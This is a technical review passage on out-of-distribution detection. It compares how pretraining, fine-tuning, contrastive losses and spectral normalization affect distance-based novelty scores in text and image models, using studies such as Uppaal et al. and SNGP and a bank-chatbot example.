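Early evidence came from softmax confidence rather than distance. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, and tested them on text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts, image captions and news. The older models used ready-made word2vec and GloVe word vectors. The table gives AUROC for softmax confidence.

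| Model | Average of five sources | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.542 | 0.17 |
| Recurrent network, word2vec | 0.493 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional network, GloVe | 0.725 | 0.64 |
| BERT-base | 0.881 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large | 0.884 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.887 | 0.90 |

The bag-of-words model usually assigned higher confidence to posts on motorcycles and space than to film reviews. The transformers did much better, but catching 95% of the unfamiliar texts with BERT-base would still mean wrongly flagging a third of the reviews.

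This comparison does not isolate pretraining, because the older models also have different architectures and the study includes no transformer trained from scratch. The amount of text does not explain the difference on its own either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe's vectors come from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT's pretraining used roughly 3 billion. RoBERTa had more pretraining text than BERT, yet its average AUROC was almost the same. At the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar texts, its false alarm rate was 43%, compared with 31% for BERT-large.

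In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started with image models pretrained on large photo collections and fine-tuned them on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images from CIFAR-10. The best earlier AUROC on this test was about 0.85. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they reached 0.96.

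| Pretrained model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 0.955 |
| MLP-Mixer, which has no attention | 90.4% | 0.953 |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.901 |
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.817 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 |

The first four models were all pretrained on the same labelled collection, ImageNet-21k, so factors other than pretraining also matter. The larger ResNet classified slightly better than the transformer but was clearly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The models in the last two rows have nearly equal accuracy, and the 0.043 gap in their detection scores indicates how much labels contributed during pretraining. This matters for text because language models pretrain mostly without labels.

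The vision transformer also needed fine-tuning. Before it, the model grouped images well by class, but the Mahalanobis scores of unfamiliar automobiles were not well separated from those of familiar sunflowers and turtles. The embeddings of a related transformer nevertheless distinguished the two datasets without fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these embeddings, with one example image from each of the ten unfamiliar classes, and reached an AUROC of 0.887. With a hundred examples per class, the AUROC rose to 0.977.

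CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images, behaved similarly. It classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of candidate labels. With only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 0.695. Adding the names of the CIFAR-10 classes raised the AUROC to 0.947, although the image embeddings stayed the same. In both experiments, the pretrained model kept the unfamiliar classes distinct, but the detector needed some information about which differences counted as novel. A bank could provide this by listing common requests that its chatbot cannot handle, but it could not list every such request.

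### Near-perfect detection without fine-tuning

The strongest result in favour of pretraining comes from text. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. They scored each new text by the Mahalanobis distance between its first token's embedding and the class means, which they computed using the task's labels.

They compared this with the same score on a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned for ten passes through the data with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The table gives the false positive rate at 95%, the share of unfamiliar texts that are classified as familiar.

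| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | No fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2, film-review sentences | 0% | 8.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | MNLI, sentence pairs | 0% | 16.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | RTE, sentence pairs | 0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB, full film reviews | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | Multi30K, image captions | 0% | 17.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | NewsCategory, news items | 0% | 23.4% |
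| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150, out-of-scope requests | 0% | 18.9% |
| IMDB, full film reviews | SST-2, film-review sentences | 0.4% | 61.8% |

The untuned model performed better in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. Averaging all token embeddings instead of using only the first token's gave almost the same results for the newsgroup pairs.

Seven of the eight pairs use the same familiar dataset, newsgroup posts, which limits their variety. These posts tend to be long and often include email-style headers and signatures, so a detector could recognize them by their layout. In those seven rows, the only unfamiliar texts that ever pass as familiar are the full film reviews, which are also long. A detector that used only length would be a useful baseline.

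The two datasets in the last row, IMDB and SST-2, both contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, so this is domain shift without semantic shift. The detector flags 99.6% of the SST-2 sentences. But in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, RoBERTa-large trained on IMDB classified 91.0% of SST-2 sentences correctly, only slightly below its 94.3% on IMDB. Rejecting every flagged sentence would therefore discard mostly correct answers, so the detected shift gives little reason to abstain.

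### Why intent classification seems to disagree

On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance worked well partly because of a geometry that RoBERTa developed only during fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the table above, where fine-tuning made detection worse.

The kind of shift explains most of the disagreement. Uppaal and colleagues describe the seven newsgroup pairs as semantic shift because the labels differ, but the pairs also involve domain shift because the kind of text changes. To test semantic shift alone, they divided NewsCategory, a set of HuffPost news items, by topic, with politics, business, crime and religion among the familiar topics and food, sports, travel and science among the unfamiliar ones. The untuned model's AUROC fell to 0.550, and it classified 94% of the unfamiliar items as familiar.

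A sharper test keeps the unfamiliar texts roughly constant and changes only what counts as familiar. The table shows the results for two datasets, using the Mahalanobis distance on models without fine-tuning. The last figure comes from Ren and colleagues' experiments with BERT, and the others come from RoBERTa.

| Unfamiliar texts | Familiar texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HuffPost news items | Newsgroup posts | 1.000 |
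| HuffPost news items | HuffPost news on other topics | 0.550 |
| Out-of-scope requests from CLINC150 | Newsgroup posts | 1.000 |
| Out-of-scope requests from CLINC150 | In-scope requests from CLINC150 | 0.75 |

Out-of-scope requests that are trivial to detect among newsgroup posts are hard to detect among other requests. An untuned model screening inputs to the bank's chatbot would probably catch a pasted news article but could easily miss the mortgage request.

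Performance depends on the choice of score as well as on whether the shift is in domain or meaning. On the NewsCategory split, the distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.816, while the Mahalanobis distance had 0.550 on the same embeddings. On CLINC150 with untuned BERT, the relative Mahalanobis distance also did much better than the plain one. Pretrained embeddings therefore contain much information about new meanings that the plain Mahalanobis distance misses. Fine-tuning is still worthwhile with a better score. It further improved the relative distance on CLINC150, and without it, 85% of the unfamiliar items in NewsCategory still passed as familiar at the usual threshold for the nearest-neighbour score.

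### What fine-tuning does to the geometry

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places all newsgroup posts in one narrow cluster. The class means of the 20 topics are on average 1.5 degrees apart, while a post lies 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own class, so the topics overlap almost completely. Text from another source forms a separate cluster, which makes it easy to detect.

One pass of fine-tuning moves the class means to 91 degrees apart and leaves posts about 20 degrees from their own class means. A classifier needs this separation, but it opens up space between the classes. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model pulls an unfamiliar text toward the known classes and places it in the gap between the most similar ones, closer to the familiar data than it was before fine-tuning.

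The next table follows the Mahalanobis distance through fine-tuning with cross-entropy. Each cell gives AUROC, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

| Passes through the training data | Newsgroup posts vs RTE | IMDB vs SST-2 | NewsCategory, split by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.961 (79.1%) | 0.951 (93.8%) | 0.829 (74.5%) |
| 10 | 0.945 (85.8%) | 0.893 (93.9%) | 0.887 (89.0%) |

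Fine-tuning weakens detection when the source of the text changes and strengthens it when only the topic changes. On IMDB, nine extra passes over the training data raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and lowered AUROC by 0.058, so stopping early would have improved detection with almost no loss of accuracy. On the split by topic, stopping after one pass would have reduced both accuracy and detection.

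Training only the output layer would preserve the pretrained embeddings, but it reached only 61% accuracy on newsgroup posts after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. A developer who can run two encoders can more simply use the untuned one to detect text from a new source and the fine-tuned one to classify text and detect new meanings. For the bank, a high score from the untuned encoder would indicate something like a phone transcript, and a high score from the fine-tuned encoder something like a mortgage request. The bank might want to answer the transcript and decline the mortgage request, so two separate scores are more useful than one combined measure of novelty.

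### Contrastive fine-tuning

Contrastive training shapes distances directly through the loss, which makes it a rival to Lipschitz constraints. In the supervised version, the loss for example i is

loss_i = −(1/|P|) Σ_(p in P) log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_(a in A) exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

Here each z is an embedding scaled to length one, P contains the other examples in the batch with the same label, and A contains all the other examples in the batch, whatever their label. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in angle affect the loss. Suppose a batch holds two lost-card messages and one balance request, and τ is 0.1. If the first lost-card message has a cosine of 0.9 with both of the others, its loss is 0.69. If its cosine with the balance request falls to 0.7, the loss is 0.13, and at 0.1 it is almost zero. Training therefore pulls messages with the same label together and pushes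 messages with different labels apart.

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues proposed a contrastive objective for detecting unfamiliar text with pretrained transformers. Uppaal and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with the supervised loss above added to cross-entropy. Averaging their Mahalanobis results over the seven newsgroup pairs gives the following.

| Training | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar texts admitted |
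|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.963 | 19.2% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 0.964 | 18.5% |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues | 0.970 | 15.5% |
| No fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.2% |

The contrastive gains are small and uneven. The 2021 method accepted 0.5% of image captions, compared with 17.5% for cross-entropy, but it accepted more of the news items, 38.3% compared with 23.4%. On the NewsCategory split, where fine-tuning is necessary, the supervised contrastive loss had an AUROC of 0.877 after ten training passes, no better than the 0.887 for cross-entropy.

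Contrastive training can make novelty detection worse, as it did on IMDB. After ten passes, the supervised contrastive loss had placed the means of positive and negative reviews 168 degrees apart, nearly opposite, with each review about 4 degrees from its mean. The clusters were much tighter than those cross-entropy produced, yet 80% of the SST-2 sentences passed as familiar, compared with 62% after cross-entropy. A plausible reason is that the model represented nearly every text as either positive or negative, so a favourable sentence from another source landed near the mean of the positive reviews.

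A Lipschitz lower bound conflicts with a contrastive loss within a class, because the bound prevents the network from merging different texts, while the loss decreases when texts with the same label are merged. Contrastive training also controls distances only among the training examples, so it does not guarantee where the network will place a request with none of the known labels.

### What spectral normalization adds to image classifiers

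If pretraining replaces the distance constraint, spectral normalization should help most in networks that had no pretraining. In their 2022 experiments, Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch with spectral normalization alone, with a Gaussian process output layer alone, and with both (SNGP). The table gives AUROC for softmax confidence, averaged over ten seeds.

| Familiar → unfamiliar images | Plain network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian-process layer only | Both |
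|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |

The Gaussian-process layer accounts for almost all of the improvement. Adding spectral normalization changes the AUROC by between −0.004 and +0.011, and the largest gain is smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between seeds. The Dempster-Shafer score, which responds to the overall level of the logits, shows the same pattern. When the unfamiliar images are house numbers, its AUROC is 0.984 with the Gaussian-process layer alone and 0.982 with spectral normalization added.

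The constraint appeared much more useful in the first SNGP experiments, from 2020. On the same pair of image sets, the plain network had an AUPR of 0.781, compared with 0.974 for spectral normalization alone, 0.976 for the Gaussian-process layer alone and 0.990 for the combination. The later figures are AUROC, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The training or test procedure probably also changed, since the plain network's accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 72.9% in 2020 and 79.0% in 2022. The constraint may have compensated for a weaker baseline in 2020. The newer results are a better guide to what the constraint adds to a well-trained classifier, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

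Adding spectral normalization to BERT with a Gaussian-process layer raised its AUROC on CLINC150 by 0.028, more than twice the largest gain in the table of image results. This is the opposite of what the replacement argument predicts, since BERT is the pretrained model. But the constraint applied only to the pooler, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of preserving distances, and Vazhentsev and colleagues, who also constrained a single matrix, found no clear benefit.

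Preserving more distinctions can even make a distance score worse. When Liu and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance between embeddings from CIFAR-10 models to detect CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC was 0.891 with the plain network but 0.742 with SNGP. The relative distance raised SNGP's AUROC to 0.899. They suggest that models with a Gaussian-process layer retain background features, and that these interfere with the plain distance. With the untuned BERT on CLINC150, the plain distance also worked poorly and the relative distance worked much better. If an embedding discards little, the score needs to separate relevant differences from irrelevant ones.

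### A constraint that may hardly act

A null result for spectral normalization is weak evidence that distance constraints are unnecessary if the bound is too loose to change the network. Liu and colleagues used a bound of 6 for these image classifiers, which is far too loose for the distance-preserving theorem to apply.

In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) tested two bounds on a smaller residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They froze the network and compared several ways of adding uncertainty estimates to its output. The table gives SNGP's AUROC, averaged over five runs.

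| Unfamiliar images | No normalization | Bound of 3 | Bound of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.863 |
| Random noise | 0.886 | 0.941 | 0.874 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 0.839 | 0.880 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.865 |
| Places | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.925 |
| Textures | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.982 |

A bound of 7 gave nearly the same results as no bound, so it probably altered few of the weights. A bound of 3 helped on four sets and hurt on two. The bound of 6 that Liu and colleagues used may also have done little, although their network was larger and could have behaved differently. If their bound did do little, their 2022 ablation shows that a loose constraint is unnecessary but does not settle whether a tight one helps.

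SNGP was the only method in this test whose results depended heavily on the bound. For softmax confidence, AUROC on house numbers stayed between 0.941 and 0.945 whatever the bound. For DDU, which fits a Gaussian to each class, it rose from 0.936 without normalization to 0.946 and 0.948 with it. Steger and colleagues conclude that residual connections often keep a network sensitive enough to distance even without spectral normalization. That is reasonable for most of the methods they tested, but the SNGP results don't support it.

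Their own method is a Bayesian treatment of the last layer, which estimates uncertainty about the output weights and leaves the rest of the network fixed. It replaces the output layer with ten linear heads and trains them to agree on labelled images but differ on a separate unlabelled set. At test time, disagreement among the heads indicates an unfamiliar input. With CIFAR-100 as the unlabelled set, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.963 both without normalization and with a bound of 3, higher than SNGP's best result of 0.942. The comparison is not quite fair to SNGP, which was trained without the additional images, but it does show that a better output layer can improve detection with an unconstrained network more than a constraint improves SNGP.

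This method depends critically on the choice of additional data. On a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, forcing the heads to disagree on the CIFAR-100 training images themselves lowered the AUROC on house numbers to 0.458, below chance. The method therefore replaces an assumption about the network with an assumption about which unlabelled images resemble those the system will meet. Each network learned only from the dataset it classified, without broad pretraining, so the experiments cannot show how a last-layer method would behave on a language model.

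### Has the model already seen the "novel" text?

Results for pretrained models have a weakness that results for networks trained from scratch do not, because an input unlike the task's training data may still resemble the pretraining data. RoBERTa's pretraining text included Wikipedia and news, and RTE, which is used here as a test of novelty, draws its sentences from the same kinds of source. Pretraining may therefore have already given RoBERTa a well-organized region of embedding space for text like RTE's.

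This is not a problem for a detector that only has to recognize requests a service doesn't handle, and Uppaal and colleagues accordingly define familiarity by the task's data. But it limits what we can conclude from their result about distance awareness. Separating two domains that the model has learned to distinguish is easier than placing a truly new domain far from both. Text written after the pretraining data was collected would be a better test, provided its form or subject was also new.

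The overlap is more direct in the vision experiments. ImageNet-21k has labelled categories for cats, trucks and aeroplanes, which are also classes in CIFAR-10. The pretrained transformer had therefore already been trained to classify these kinds of object before it was used to detect CIFAR-10 images as outside the CIFAR-100 classes. The transformer pretrained without labels avoids part of this problem, and its AUROC was lower but still above the earlier record.

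A test on bacterial DNA shows how researchers can introduce contamination deliberately. Fort and colleagues pretrained a BERT-style model to fill in hidden letters in DNA sequences, then fine-tuned it to recognize ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. They tested it on 60 unfamiliar classes discovered after 2016. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.648 for a convolutional network without pretraining. But to improve performance, they had added unlabelled validation data to the pretraining set, including 60 other unfamiliar classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also used validation data with unfamiliar classes to choose when to stop training. This choice alone could matter a great deal, because Ren and colleagues saw a similar model's AUROC fall sharply during fine-tuning.

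The DNA experiment includes a rare independent measure of input distance. Fort and colleagues calculated the genetic distance from each unfamiliar class of bacteria to the nearest familiar one. For the convolutional network, this distance explained none of the variation between classes in the Mahalanobis score's AUROC (r² = 0.0000). With pretraining, AUROC increased more clearly with genetic distance. This comparison is closer to direct evidence of distance awareness than any single AUROC, because it tests whether detection improves as inputs get farther away.

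Even without contamination, pretraining does not guarantee that novelty detection will work on untested data. A method that succeeds on eight pairs of datasets can still fail on a ninth, and a developer who had seen only those eight results would not have expected near-chance performance on the NewsCategory split. Distance constraints have an advantage in principle, because a bound also holds for untested inputs, but the bounds available for transformers are too loose for this to help in practice.

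### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here varies pretraining and constraints independently in the same transformer. Doing so would require at least four versions of one model, with and without pretraining and with and without a constraint. If pretraining makes the constraint unnecessary, the constraint should help the version without pretraining but not the pretrained one. If it helps both equally, it provides a benefit that pretraining does not.

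For the result to be meaningful, the constraint should cover every layer and apply during pretraining as well as fine-tuning, because imposing it on a finished checkpoint would disturb what the model has learned. The experimenters should report how much the constraint changes the weights, because a bound too loose to change them much, like the bound of 7 in the image experiments, would not be a real test. The four models should also have similar accuracy when compared. Fort and colleagues did this by stopping the stronger model early, and the same approach would work here if the task had enough labelled data for a transformer without pretraining to learn it.

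Each model would need both an ordinary output layer and a Gaussian-process layer, because the 2022 results suggest that the output layer matters more than the constraint. The test sets should separate a change of source from a change of meaning, and should include text newer than the pretraining data. To separate distance preservation from ordinary regularization, another comparison could replace the constraint with a penalty that shrinks the weights equally without controlling their largest singular values. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* uses a design with the same aim.

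The test also needs enough runs, because AUROC varied by about 0.01 between seeds in the SNGP experiments on BERT. The test subtracts the constraint's effect with pretraining from its effect without pretraining, so the result combines four averages. With n runs of each model, its standard error is 0.01 × √(4/n), or 0.02/√n. Each of the four models therefore needs 16 runs for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors. For the pretrained models, each run needs its own pretraining if the standard error is to include variation from pretraining. Ten runs of each model, the number Liu and colleagues used, could detect a difference of about 0.013.
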